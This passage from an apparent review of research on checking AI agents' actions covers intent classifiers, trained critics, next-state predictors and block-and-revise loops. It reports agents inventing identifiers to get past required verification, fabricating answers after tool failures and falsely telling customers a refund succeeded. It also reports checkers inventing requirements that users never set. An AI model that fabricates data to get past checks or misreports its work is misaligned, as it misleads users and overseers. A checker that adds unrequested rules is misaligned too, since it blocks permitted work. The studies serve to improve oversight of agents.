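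|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 24 | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 84 | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 35 | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

These samples are small as well, and in another comparison in the same paper, Claude Code's checker missed 10 of 24 cases, or 42%. But all three products made far fewer errors after the statement was added. The results probably differ from Anthropic's own largely because of the choice of actions. A checker can recognise an obviously dangerous command from its text, but an ordinary command that exceeds the user's permission looks like any other.

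Using a stronger model as the checker did not solve the problem. Misses did not fall for Codex or Qwen Code. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused all 197 second-stage requests, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict. False blocks on a set of 224 authorised actions rose from 23 to 134.

Giving the checkers more information about the situation did not help much either. The average miss rate was 58% with the usual inputs, 62% with tool results added, and 59% with details of the action's target added as well, though false blocks fell from 25% to 16%. Anthropic likewise found that its classifier did worse on overreaching actions when it received the agent's messages and tool results. The checkers most lacked a clear account of the agent's authority. Dana's shop could supply one by stating that the agent may refund only the order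 a customer has identified.

### Critics trained to recognise errors

The intent checks above use general-purpose models. Developers can also train a critic on examples of right and wrong actions, but they first have to find enough wrong ones. Recordings of computer use mostly show people doing things correctly, and a failed run doesn't reveal which step caused the failure.

In *OS-Oracle*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) created examples of mistakes from correct steps. They had a program repeat clicks that had already worked, continue after a task was finished, or select the wrong button. In other cases, the program placed the agent on an unexpected screen and treated every action except going back as wrong. GPT-4o then wrote an explanation of each correct or incorrect step. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the resulting examples, about 160,000 correct and 150,000 incorrect.

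Even after training on 310,000 examples, the critic correctly judged only 68.0% of 738 proposed actions that human experts had labelled. The same model scored 58.3% before training, and GPT-5 scored 68.2%.

The critic helped only slightly on live tasks. In OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, it raised the success rate of the agent UI-TARS-1.5-7B from 29.2% to 31.0%. Each time the critic rejected an action, the agent had to propose another, up to three attempts. GPT-4o, which had judged 62.2% of the labelled actions correctly, tended to lower the agent's success rate when it served as the critic. Wu and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate judgements that led the agent into the wrong states.

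*OS-Oracle*'s critic judges one step at a time from a screenshot and the history of the run. Lee, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents*, argue that earlier critics often lose track of what an agent has already done, and that they rely too heavily on the agent's description of its action. An agent may say it is opening a folder called "SpecialProjects" while its click coordinates point somewhere else, and a critic that reads only the description will approve the click.

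Their system, HiViG, therefore tracks the agent's progress and checks its clicks. Before the agent chooses an action, the critic updates a short summary of what the agent has achieved. After the agent proposes a click, the system marks the exact spot on the screenshot. The critic then identifies what lies under the mark, predicts what will happen and judges whether that would help with the task. The researchers trained the critic on 20,000 examples for the summaries and 32,000 for the checks. They hid the agent's description in 30% of the checking examples so that the critic had to look at the screen.

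Across web, phone and desktop tasks, HiViG raised Gemini 3 Flash's average success rate from 41.4% to 50.4% and Qwen3-VL-32B's from 31.0% to 38.3%. Some other critics made agents worse; an untrained 8-billion-parameter model, for example, lowered Gemini's average to 39.9%.

Much of HiViG's gain came from the summaries, however, and those are not a check on proposed actions. Lee and colleagues tested the two parts separately on the web tasks:

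| Parts in use | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30.0% | 13.5% |
| Check on each action | 35.1% | 21.4% |
| Summary of progress | 42.9% | 23.4% |
| Both | 45.5% | 25.3% |

Once Gemini had the summaries, adding the check raised its success rate by only 2.6 points. Helping an agent remember what it has done can evidently prevent more mistakes than checking its next action. The summaries also added less time than the check. With Qwen3-VL-32B as the agent, an average step took 8.2 seconds with neither, 11.5 with the summaries, 15.2 with the check and 17.4 with both.

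### Predicting the next state

HiViG's critic predicts what an action will do as part of its judgement. Other systems rely mainly on this prediction, using a *world model*, which predicts how a situation will change after an action. This approach could in principle catch mistakes that look harmless when proposed. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that changes a computer's main Python version to get one project running. The project then works, but other programs that depended on the old version stop working, and repairing the damage may mean reinstalling the system.

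An action can cause harm that doesn't show on the next screen, so predicting only that screen would miss it. Simulating many steps ahead is also unreliable, because prediction errors build up. Chen and colleagues instead have the model describe the action's immediate result and its likely longer-term effect on the task, and compare both with written safety rules. Their tests consist largely of attacks, so they provide little evidence of how well this works for an agent's own mistakes.

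Yu and colleagues report more detailed results for SeerGuard, which checks agents that operate phones. It first screens the user's instruction for obvious harm. Then, before each action, it uses the current screenshot and the proposed action to describe the screen that would follow, and labels the action safe or unsafe with a reason. A description takes much less compute to produce than an image and usually contains what matters for safety, such as whether a payment page will open. Screening an instruction took less than half a second, and checking an action took about 1.7 seconds.

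The researchers tested the predictions with yes-or-no questions about the next screen, which guessing would get right about half the time. SeerGuard's model answered 76.2% correctly, compared with 72.7% for GPT-5.1 and 83.2% for people.

On the 204 recorded phone tasks, the model identified 79.4% of the unsafe ones, and 66.4% of its warnings were correct. That works out to 21 missed among the 102 unsafe recordings and 41 false alarms among the 102 safe ones. The model was also poor at locating the first unsafe step, averaging 0.36 on a scale that gave 1 point for the exact step and took off 0.2 for each step of error. It judged complete recordings in this test, but in use it has to recognise the unsafe step before the agent carries it out.

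Yu and colleagues then added SeerGuard to three agents and gave them 150 high-risk and 100 low-risk tasks. They publish the results as weighted scores. Working backwards from those scores gives these approximate rates, without and with SeerGuard:

| Agent's model | High-risk tasks completed | Low-risk tasks refused | Low-risk tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 37% → 13% | 1% → 22% | 92% → 65% |
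| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% → 16% | 0% → 26% | 93% → 69% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43% → 13% | 0% → 17% | 42% → 34% |

The paper describes the loss of usefulness as minimal, but two of the agents went from completing more than nine in ten low-risk tasks to about two in three. SeerGuard ends the task when it labels an action unsafe, so a single false alarm makes the task fail. The high-risk tasks also include harmful requests and planted instructions, so the reduction in that column doesn't measure how many honest mistakes SeerGuard prevents.

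### What a checker can invent

A model that checks an agent's actions can hallucinate just as the agent can, for example by adding a requirement that the user never set. Fang and colleagues describe a household task in which the agent correctly heated an apple and put it in the fridge, but GPT-4 Turbo, acting as the checker, questioned whether the apple needed slicing first. In another task, it questioned whether a cup contained a drink that somebody should check before heating it. The researchers note that such concerns might be useful in a real kitchen, but as judgements of whether the agent had followed its instructions, they were false alarms. When Fang and colleagues tried models from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, performance did not consistently improve with size.

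Training can also teach a checker extra requirements. In one of the unsafe examples that Yu and colleagues describe, a user asks an agent to open the Amazon app and buy a white T-shirt. The agent clicks the checkout button, which is labelled as an unauthorised payment. The user had asked for the purchase, though asking for confirmation before paying may still be a sensible policy. A checker that learns from such examples could block a correct action and report that the user never authorised it.

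A checker can also infer permission that the user never gave, as when auto mode's classifier treats "clean up the PR" as consent to overwrite shared history. The result is a miss, rather than the false block that an invented requirement causes.

Checkers that predict an action's result can get it wrong. SeerGuard's model gave the wrong answer to almost a quarter of the questions about the next screen. If it predicts that a button will open a payment page when the button only shows a price, its reason for blocking the click will be false but may sound convincing. If the check blocks the action, nobody can compare the prediction with the real result, because the action never runs.

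A critic's stated reason may not match its verdict. While training their critic, Wu and colleagues found that it sometimes explained why an action was correct and then rejected it. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the explanation and the verdict agreed in 90.5% of cases. Rewarding the model for agreement raised this to 99.6%, but accuracy was slightly lower, at 65.3% instead of 66.1%.

ProvenanceGuard limits invention by requiring evidence for an action's arguments and by hiding the proposed action from the model that looks for alternatives. But a model still decides what counts as evidence and which alternatives are plausible. It could wrongly treat a clear request as ambiguous and block the action. If Dana asks for a refund on order 4417 and the check invents a rule that she must return the kettle first, the agent may tell her to return it.

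## What an agent does after its action is blocked

If a check stops the refund on order 4471, the shop keeps its $180, but Dana still doesn't have her $40, so the agent has to propose something else. In a common arrangement called the *block-and-revise loop*, the harness withholds the action, gives the agent a reason and lets it try again. In *OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate computers, the agent revises its proposal from the same state, because the blocked action has changed nothing.

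*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a simulated airline. A customer says they booked a flight 10 hours ago and wants to cancel it for a full refund. The agent looks up the booking and tries to refund it. A checker rejects the refund because the ticket is basic economy without insurance and the airline's record shows that the customer bought it more than 24 hours ago. The agent then explains the rule, holds to it when the customer insists, and transfers the case to a person. This counts as a success because the airline's policy did not allow the refund.

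An agent may keep proposing unacceptable actions, so developers limit the number of attempts. Claude Code's auto mode escalates to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, according to Anthropic, and ends the process if no user is available. The design in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) blocks the call permanently at its limit and sends a person the full history, including all the feedback the agent received. Other systems abandon the action. In a simulated negotiation described in *Organizational Control Layer* (2026), a seller agent gets one chance to revise a rejected offer, and after a second rejection it makes no offer that round. In their experiments, Sah and colleagues let the last proposal run after three rejections in one turn so that the run can continue.

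False blocks are less disruptive when the agent can try again. Anthropic reports that a false block in auto mode typically leads to a single retry, after which the agent usually finds another way. At Gusto, one of the companies using auto mode, about 10% of sessions include at least one block.

### The Verifier Tax

Sah and colleagues measured how often an agent with such a loop completes its task properly. They used τ-bench, the predecessor of the customer-service benchmark on which Kang and colleagues tested their search for ways back. The agent talks to a simulated customer, follows a company's written policy and changes a database through tools. They ran 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks three times with each combination of two open models and three designs, for 2,970 runs in total.

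In the baseline design, every action ran immediately. In the second, Triad, the same model planned each step, proposed an action and then checked it. Triad-Safety also gave the checker explicit policy rules.

A run was a *success* if the database ended up in the expected state. It was a *safe success* if the agent also broke no rules, and an *unsafe success* if it broke at least one. The rules prohibited changing records before verifying the customer's identity, making irreversible transactions without confirmation, and inventing data. The safe success rate over *n* runs is (1/*n*) Σ *R*ᵢ(1 − *V*ᵢ), where *R*ᵢ is 1 if run *i* succeeded, *V*ᵢ is 1 if the agent broke a rule in that run, and each is 0 otherwise. The unsafe success rate is the overall success rate minus the safe success rate.

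The table compares the baseline with Triad-Safety:

| Model and tasks | Success, baseline → checked | Safe success, baseline → checked | Success after a "policy" rejection | Tokens, relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% → 23.3% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 20.9% | 2.8× |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% → 21.5% | 0.0% → 0.6% | 17.4% | 2.6× |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% → 25.3% | 0.7% → 4.7% | 23.9% | 2.2× |
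| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% → 5.5% | 2.6% → 2.9% | 6.1% | 2.0× |

The highest safe success rate in any setting was 5.3%, for GLM-4-9B on the airline tasks with Triad. Yet for GPT-OSS-20B on the retail tasks, the paper reports that the checker intercepted 94.1% of the proposed actions that broke the rules. Each proposal is counted separately, so rejecting the same forbidden action three times counts as three interceptions.

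The "verifier tax" is the extra computation. Both checked designs used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) as the baseline. Some of the extra tokens went to the planning step, which the baseline lacked, so adding only a checker should require fewer.

The paper summarises recovery after a block as ranging from 21% to near 0%, where recovery means that the run ended in success, whether safe or unsafe. These figures appear to come from different measures. The 21% matches GPT-OSS-20B's success rate after what the study calls policy rejections in the airline tasks. The figure near 0% is for safety rejections in the retail tasks, of which GPT-OSS-20B had only three. It had 25 safety rejections in the airline tasks and recovered after 32% of them.

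Recovery rates after policy rejections were also close to the models' overall success rates. Across the 1,980 runs with a checker, 18.7% of those with rejections but no tool errors succeeded, compared with 21.3% of those with neither and 7.7% of those with both. These models failed most tasks whether or not anything blocked them, so the low recovery rates are weak evidence about the effect of a block.

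### Invented identifiers

Sah and colleagues attribute most of the unsafe successes to *integrity leaks*, in which the agent invents an identifier to get past a required step. In one baseline run, a customer wanted to change a delivery address but was reluctant to share personal details. The agent searched for a "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, which the customer hadn't mentioned. The simulated shop accepted the search and gave the agent access to an account, and the run counted as a success. The paper's table lists invented data in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs, but the text describes this figure as a share of violations.

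A checker that only reads text can easily miss a hallucinated order number, because it can have the same format as a real one. The checker has to trace where the agent got the number.

The paper proposes a "strict grounding gate", a program that accepts an identifier only if it appears in an earlier tool result. The gate would not depend on a model's judgement, but Sah and colleagues did not test it. It would also have to accept details the customer has typed, or the agent could never look anyone up. With that addition, it would have stopped the search for John Doe. It would not stop the refund on order 4471, because that number is real and appears in Dana's order list.

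### What the checker let through

Sah and colleagues conclude that checkers are good at spotting violations, while agents are bad at finding an acceptable alternative. However, their figures suggest that the checker missed many violations. The published rates imply about 290 unsafe successes in the runs with a checker. Forced acceptance can explain at most one of them, because only 28 runs reached three rejections in a row and just one of those succeeded. In nearly all the others, the checker must have approved the action that broke the rules.

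Many of these misses probably occurred because the checker was instructed to approve every tool that searches for data, including the identity lookups the agent needs to find out who the customer is. A lookup with an invented name would therefore have passed. If the 94.1% interception rate excludes such lookups, that would explain why it is so high even though almost every success was unsafe.

There is also little sign that blocking drove the agents to invent identifiers. GPT-OSS-20B's unsafe success rates were almost the same without a checker (22.7% and 21.2%) as with Triad-Safety (23.3% and 20.9%). *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), nevertheless describes the leaks as a way around blocked actions.

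Both models were small, and each completed less than 30% of the tasks in every setting, so stronger agents may behave differently. Dantas and colleagues found no independent replication as of August 2026 and gave the finding their lowest certainty rating.

Larger models have unsafe successes too. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) found violations in 27% to 78% of successful runs by GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench. Their definition of a violation was broader and included misstating a policy or ignoring a customer's preference. GPT-5 judged the runs, and the researchers also found contradictory scoring and accidental successes in the benchmark.

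*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) reported much better results with a different kind of check. It wrote company policies as formal rules in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and compared each proposed call with those rules, the company's records and the earlier steps of the run. On τ²-bench, five Qwen models completed 72.7% of tasks without the check and 70.9% with it when refusals came with explanations. The check blocked every call that the rules forbade. A model that checked the runs against the full written policy flagged 6.5% of them, so at least 64% were successful with no flagged violation. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison with Sah and colleagues, but this result shows that checking actions need not leave safe success near zero.

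### Interrupting an agent that was right

Even this check lowered the success rate when it refused actions without explanation. The rate fell to 68.9%, which is about 53 fewer successes in 1,390 runs. Without the check, agents made at least 33 forbidden calls, in 28 runs. Whether preventing those calls is worth the lost successes depends on how much harm the calls would have done.

An accurate critic can do far more damage. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict whether an agent would fail. Its AUROC was 0.94, meaning it gave a failing example a higher risk score than a successful one about 94% of the time. When the model predicted failure during a run, the system either undid the agent's latest action and let the agent retry, or left the action in place and added a warning. The system could intervene up to three times per run.

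The researchers tried four variants on questions that require several facts (HotPotQA), general assistant tasks (GAIA) and simulated household tasks (ALFWorld). These are the success rates without the critic and with the best variant:

| Agent's model | HotPotQA | GAIA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 54.7% | 18.9% → 14.5% | 5.8% → 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 70.3% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 14.7% → 15.8% |
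| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 38.5% | 46.7% → 16.7% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

Interventions rescue some runs that would have failed and disrupt others that would have succeeded. Let *p* be the share of runs that fail without intervention, *r* the share of those that intervention rescues, and *d* the share of otherwise successful runs that it disrupts. Then:

change in success = *p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *d*

In a pilot on ALFWorld, Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of its tasks without intervention. Intervention rescued about 12% of the runs that would have failed (*r*) and caused failure in about 56% of the runs that would have succeeded (*d*). The formula gives a net gain of 4.5 percentage points in the success rate. If the agent had failed only half its tasks, the same values of *r* and *d* would have produced a loss of 22 points. Intervention helps only when the failure rate without it, *p*, is greater than *d*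 / (*r* + *d*), which is about 82% here.

Nearly all the damage came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent was already about to succeed. Undoing a correct answer often led the agent to search unnecessarily instead, which triggered further interventions. Using the critic to time interventions hardly helped. With Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA, the agent succeeded 51.0% of the time with the critic's interventions and 49.0% with random interventions at the same rate.

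The high AUROC may also overstate how well the critic could tell which runs needed help. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) shows that a predictor can score well on a mixture of tasks by recognising the hard ones, even if it cannot tell a failing run from a successful one on the same task.

Vasudev and colleagues studied agents whose actions were undone rather than blocked, but the agent is in much the same position either way. For example, if a check wrongly refuses the $40 refund on order 4417, the shop's agent might conclude that Dana meant her other order.

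### What to tell the agent

Sankar and colleagues compared refusals with no explanation to refusals with guidance on what to do next. Without an explanation, agents often repeated the same call, and they later carried out only 34 of 620 refused actions properly (5.5%). With guidance that identified the broken rule and included a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm, they properly carried out 48 of 526 (9.1%). Blocked calls fell from 983 to 719. Overall task success rose by two percentage points, which could be due to chance.

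These recovery rates are low partly because some refused actions should never happen. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) points out that if an agent can't fix a permission denial, it should stop and tell the user.

Some permission problems are fixable, however, and the wording can then decide whether the agent tries. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, replayed tasks up to a chosen call, made that call fail and varied the error message. They tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra. These were tool errors, not verdicts from a checker, but the agent receives both as text in place of a result. In one set of tasks, the service rejected a call until the agent logged in again. The average recovery rates were:

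| Message | Tasks recovered |
|---|---|
| Cause of the failure only | 0% |
| Cause, plus "Please re-authorize to continue." | 28% |
| Cause, plus the name of the login tool to call | 53% |

The wording mattered most when the agent couldn't tell from its own call what it needed to do, and made little difference when the mistake was visible in the call, such as an amount in the wrong format.

Advice that an agent can't follow may be worse than no advice. When a login had expired, the agents recovered in 82% of cases if the error message gave only the cause. They recovered in 45% if the message also included an instruction to run a terminal command, which they couldn't do. GPT-6 Astra's recovery rate fell from 75% to 6%. It usually left the repair to the user, although it had a login tool that would have worked. A refusal should name a step that the agent can take with its own tools.

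An agent sometimes repeats a blocked action even after a clear explanation of what was wrong. *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent* (2026) reports that one model sent the same faulty call four times after a refusal had named the missing fields. This may be because the failed call stays in the agent's context, where the model tends to copy it.

Longer guidance can also make an agent give up. In *AgentFaultBench* (2026), some agents did worse with a detailed message than with a neutral one, making no further calls even though they still had six tools available. They may have stopped because the message told them to report the task as incomplete if a required step remained blocked, although other parts of the message could also have been the cause. Vasudev and colleagues found that replacing a generic warning with a tailored explanation raised Qwen-3-8B's success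 rate from 49.7% to 54.0% but lowered MiniMax-M2.1's from 36.7% to 24.7%. Developers therefore need to test the wording on the model they plan to use.

The system can also supply a permitted action itself. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, which steers the model towards a permitted call while the model is still writing the call. With GPT-5, the share of runs that followed the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and task success from 66.1% to 70.6%.

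Sankar and colleagues tried something similar on recorded refusals, using a program that searched for a small, permitted change to the call. Only 252 of the 1,613 refusals were due to a wrong value that such a change could fix, and the program found a permitted version of the call for 88 of them, typically in two milliseconds. Most of these permitted versions sent a refund to the customer's original payment method. The other 1,361 refusals needed a different response, such as an earlier step, the customer's approval, a different tool or no action at all.

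## Noticing a mistake from its results

If a mistaken action gets past every check, the next chance to catch it is when its result comes back. The action may have failed, or it may have worked but been the wrong action. Suppose the shop's agent requests Dana's $40 refund and the payment service rejects the request because her card has expired. The action has had no effect, and the agent can ask her for another card. The $180 refund on order 4471, however, works but is the wrong action.

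The main ways of detecting a mistake after execution would handle the $180 refund differently:

| Method | What it compares | Outcome for the $180 refund |
|---|---|---|
| Tool error | The service's reply with known error messages | No alarm, because the service reports success |
| Before-and-after comparison | The records before and after the action | Shows that $180 has left, but not whether it should have |
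| Expected effect | The result with the agent's own prediction | No alarm, if the agent meant to refund order 4471 |
| Test | The final state with a condition set in advance | Fails, if the condition requires a refund on order 4417 |
| Independent judge | The whole run with the user's request | May catch the wrong order number |

### Errors that a tool does and doesn't report

Agents notice explicit errors more often than plausible wrong values. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, interfered with the tools of six models on 24 simulated tasks, such as booking travel and trading shares. In some runs a tool returned an explicit error, such as a timeout, and in others it returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number that was off by 20% to 60%. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of the runs with an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of those with a wrong value.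 They also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs where the call had worked, so they may have flagged some of the wrong values by chance.

Kraishan added a line to the prompt of two Claude models asking them to check every result, but this didn't help. They noticed 59.6% of the wrong values with the line and 60.6% without it. An agent that noticed a problem but didn't mention it in writing was counted as having missed it.

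These were faults in the tools, but an agent's own mistakes can also produce no error message, as with the refund on order 4471.

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, looked at what agents tell the user after a tool fails. They ran four models on tasks with real files and databases, and caused a fault in 2,100 runs. When a tool returned incomplete or degraded data without an error, the agents asserted a wrong answer in 38.3% of runs. When the system denied them permission, they asserted a wrong answer in 15.3% of runs and reported failure or gave no answer in 78.1%. In one run, an agent received half the rows of a sales file and reported total revenue of $32,000; the true figure was $48,750. The researchers call such answers fabrications, although this one was a correct sum of incomplete data.

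It isn't clear whether longer reasoning helps. Kaynar and colleagues found that the rate of fabrication rose by 8.3 percentage points when they stopped agents from reasoning in writing before acting. In Kraishan's tests, however, the rate at which models noticed faults was 9.3 percentage points lower for those trained to reason at length than for ordinary models from the same families.

A program can check results for the agent. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) describes one that compares each result with a contract, a written statement of what a valid result must look like. The program can detect only the problems that the contract covers, and the agent may disregard any warning it gives. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), agents tended to answer with a number even after a warning that the data behind it was suspect. The rate of wrong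 answers after a warning fell from 70.1% to 18.2% when a short prompt allowed agents to answer "cannot be determined".

### Checking for the expected effect

Agents that operate a phone through its screen often get no error message at all. If a tap misses a button, the screen simply stays as it was, and the agent may tap the same spot again. Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Act Blindly*, trained an agent called VeriGUI to check the effect of each action before choosing the next:

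1. **Predict.** Along with its action, the agent writes down the change it expects to see, *E*ₜ₋₁.
2. **Compare.** After the action runs, the agent compares the new screen, *S*ₜ, with that prediction.
3. **Judge.** It records "success" if the two match and "no change" if they don't.
4. **Continue or correct.** After a success, the agent moves on to the next step. Otherwise it works out what went wrong and proposes a correction.

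To create examples of failure, the researchers paired an unchanged screen with a history stating that the agent had already acted. During reinforcement learning, the model earned 1 point for a correct verdict. It lost half a point for reporting no change after an action had worked and 2 points for claiming success when nothing had changed, so the training favoured false alarms over missed failures.

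The researchers then tested VeriGUI on actions that had failed, alongside the models they had built it from:

| Model | Repeated the failed action | Chose a correct recovery | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30.0% | 35.0% | 1.06 s |
| VeriGUI-3B | 24.3% | 51.1% | 1.85 s |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 23.5% | 34.1% | 1.29 s |
| VeriGUI-7B | 15.6% | 52.5% | 2.40 s |

A run took about 3 seconds longer on average with either version of VeriGUI. The larger version completed 25.1% of live Android tasks, compared with 14.9% for the model it came from. The training also made its ordinary actions more accurate, so checking may not account for the whole gain.

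It is easier to avoid repeating a failed action than to find the right one. GPT-5.1 repeated 11.0% of the failed actions, fewer than any other model in the test, but it chose a correct recovery in 21.9% of cases.

VeriGUI's training and this test both assume that a failed action leaves the screen unchanged. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes actions that open the wrong page or crash an app. A more basic limit is that the same agent chooses the action and predicts its result, so the check only measures whether the action did what the agent intended, which may not be what Dana wanted. If the shop's agent selects order 4471 by mistake, it will expect a refund page for order 4471 and record a success when that page opens.

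### Recovering from a wrong turn

In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of mistakes. They collected failed runs by 12 agents on desktop tasks, and human experts identified the action that caused each failure. Their benchmark, GUI-RobustEval, has 1,216 test cases. In a typical case, a program replays one of these failed runs up to the mistake and as many as five steps beyond it, and then the agent under test takes over.

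The benchmark measures how often the agent's first thought shows that it has recognised the error, and how often it goes on to complete the task:

| Agent | Recognised the error | Completed the task, 1 step after the error | Completed the task, 5 steps after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 33.9% | 16.5% | 11.2% |
| Jedi-7B with GPT-5.1 | 34.6% | 44.2% | 29.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 38.0% | 34.2% | 23.3% |
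| OpenCUA-32B | 50.3% | 37.2% | 25.9% |
| RoTS-32B | 58.8% | 41.8% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 65.4% | 46.1% | 33.5% |

Every agent in the table did worse when it took over later. The benchmark also has a condition with no extra steps, but the paper describes that condition in one place as including the mistake and in another as stopping before it.

The first two rows show that recognising errors is not enough to complete a task. GPT-5.1 recognised about a third of the errors in both, but it completed far more tasks when paired with Jedi, a separate model that finds the right place to click.

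Recovery also depended on the kind of mistake. Averaged over five agents, the success rate was 42.6% after an action that had changed nothing and 12.7% after an action on the wrong target, such as the wrong file or column. This fits the distinction between an action that fails and one that works but is wrong. However, the 12.7% figure comes from only 40 original runs, and those tasks may have been harder to begin with.

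The agents in these tests took over existing runs, often ones started by other agents, with the history converted to a different format. They might find their own mistakes easier or harder to recognise. The awareness score also counts only an agent's first thought, so it excludes errors that the agent noticed a few steps later.

Too much training in looking for mistakes can make an agent less successful. Bu and colleagues trained RoTS-32B and a smaller model partly on examples of recovery. In a trial with 100,000 training examples, success on ordinary desktop tasks peaked at 21.4% when a tenth of the examples involved reflecting on errors. With three tenths, it fell to 14.8%, lower than with none. The researchers suggest that the extra examples led to unproductive reflection.

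### The delay before a mistake shows

An agent can't notice a mistake from its results until they show it, which can take many steps. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,184 failed runs by agents that write code and operate a computer through typed commands. Human annotators, working from a model's draft, marked three points in each run. The error that decided the outcome came at a median of step 7. The agent was past recovery by about step 12, meaning that it never got back on course after that, though it may still have been able to. The first visible sign of failure appeared around step 16. The median run lasted 27 steps.

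In one run, an agent tried to move into the folder that held a project's code. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then built an entire website in the wrong folder. The first error message came 21 steps after the mistake, when the agent tried to save its work and got a Git error saying that the folder was not a repository. Checking the current folder would have exposed the mistake immediately.

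*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports similar timing for 47 coding runs. It estimates when a task was lost by continuing runs repeatedly from intermediate points. The median decisive step came 28% of the way through. In seven runs, no explicit sign of failure appeared after the agent's first edit.

Having a second model watch the run doesn't remove the delay. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read runs in progress and predict whether the agent was already past recovery. It detected 18.2% of such cases when it knew only the task's name, and 28.8% when it also had the main requirements. Of its alarms, 82% were correct, but it flagged fewer than one in ten failures while the agent could still have recovered. Knowing the requirements helped most when the agent had ignored one of them, raising detection of those errors from 3% to 22%.

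### A study of 95 failed runs

Sometimes an agent gets evidence of a mistake in time to act on it but doesn't use it. Wang and colleagues measured how often this happened in 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. Of these runs, 88 came from Who&When, a public collection of failed attempts at research questions. Claude, an AI model, read each run in full and recorded where the fault began, whether anything contradicted it before the failure, and how the agents responded.

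Faults occurred early in the Who&When runs, at a median of 18% of the way through. The median gap between the fault and the visible failure was 67% of the run. Across all 95 runs, 42% of the faults were wrong decisions by agents that had adequate information. Another 26% were fabrications, such as reporting a search that never happened, and 11% were observations that an agent had misread or dropped. Some agents gave a tool an invented placeholder instead of a real access key or file name, and the tool still reported success.

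| What the study recorded | Runs out of 95 |
|---|---|
| Evidence contradicted the error before the failure | 68 |
| An agent acted on that evidence | 7 |
| An agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on | 19 |
| An agent received the evidence and never mentioned it | 41 |
| An agent, tool or verifier flagged a deviation | 29 |
| A response followed, usually a new plan or a retry | 34 |
| The response removed part of the wrong state | 4 |
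| The response removed all of the wrong state | 0 |
| Restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough | 35 |

In one run, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. When agents did respond to a problem, they typically changed their next action but kept the underlying false belief, so the problem came back in another form. This also limits how much restoring an earlier state can help. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, and a restored agent would have followed them again.

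The sample contains no successful repairs partly because the researchers chose only failed runs, and a run in which the agent notices and repairs a mistake will usually succeed. Zhao and colleagues also examined 610 successful coding runs, and in 71% of them the agent had recovered from at least one error. Visible signs of error were about equally common in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%), but agents responded to at least one sign in 92% of the successful runs and 37% of the failed ones. Some of that difference may be due to easier tasks, where errors may be simpler to fix.

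The study has other weaknesses. Nobody measured how closely human annotators would agree with Claude's records. However, in 59% of the Who&When runs, Claude placed the fault within one step of the mistake that people had earlier marked as decisive. In at least 92 of the 95 runs, no action touched a shared or outside system, so the results may not apply to actions such as issuing refunds or sending emails.

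Wang and colleagues also estimated that an independent judge that read the unused evidence could have caught 74% of the errors, and that rechecking the agent's beliefs against its environment could have caught 43%. They judged each error by reading the runs, and didn't run the agents again with the safeguards in place.

### Tests and independent judges

An agent's report is weak evidence that it has done its job. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 failed customer-service runs from τ²-bench, in which the database did not end up in the expected state. In 616 of them (36%), the agent's last message claimed success. One airline agent told a customer that a $686 refund had gone through, although the database had no record of it.

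False claims made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom. The simulated customer in the telecom tasks could check the result independently, which may have discouraged false claims or exposed them before the conversation ended. The tasks differ in other ways, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

Such claims also mislead models acting as judges. Advani tried five models with five prompts, and also gave them the full task specification. None had an AUROC above 0.65, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The judges tended to treat a confident closing message as proof that the task was complete. A simple program that weighed words and phrases scored 0.83 on unfamiliar tasks, but it first needed labelled examples from the same kind of work.

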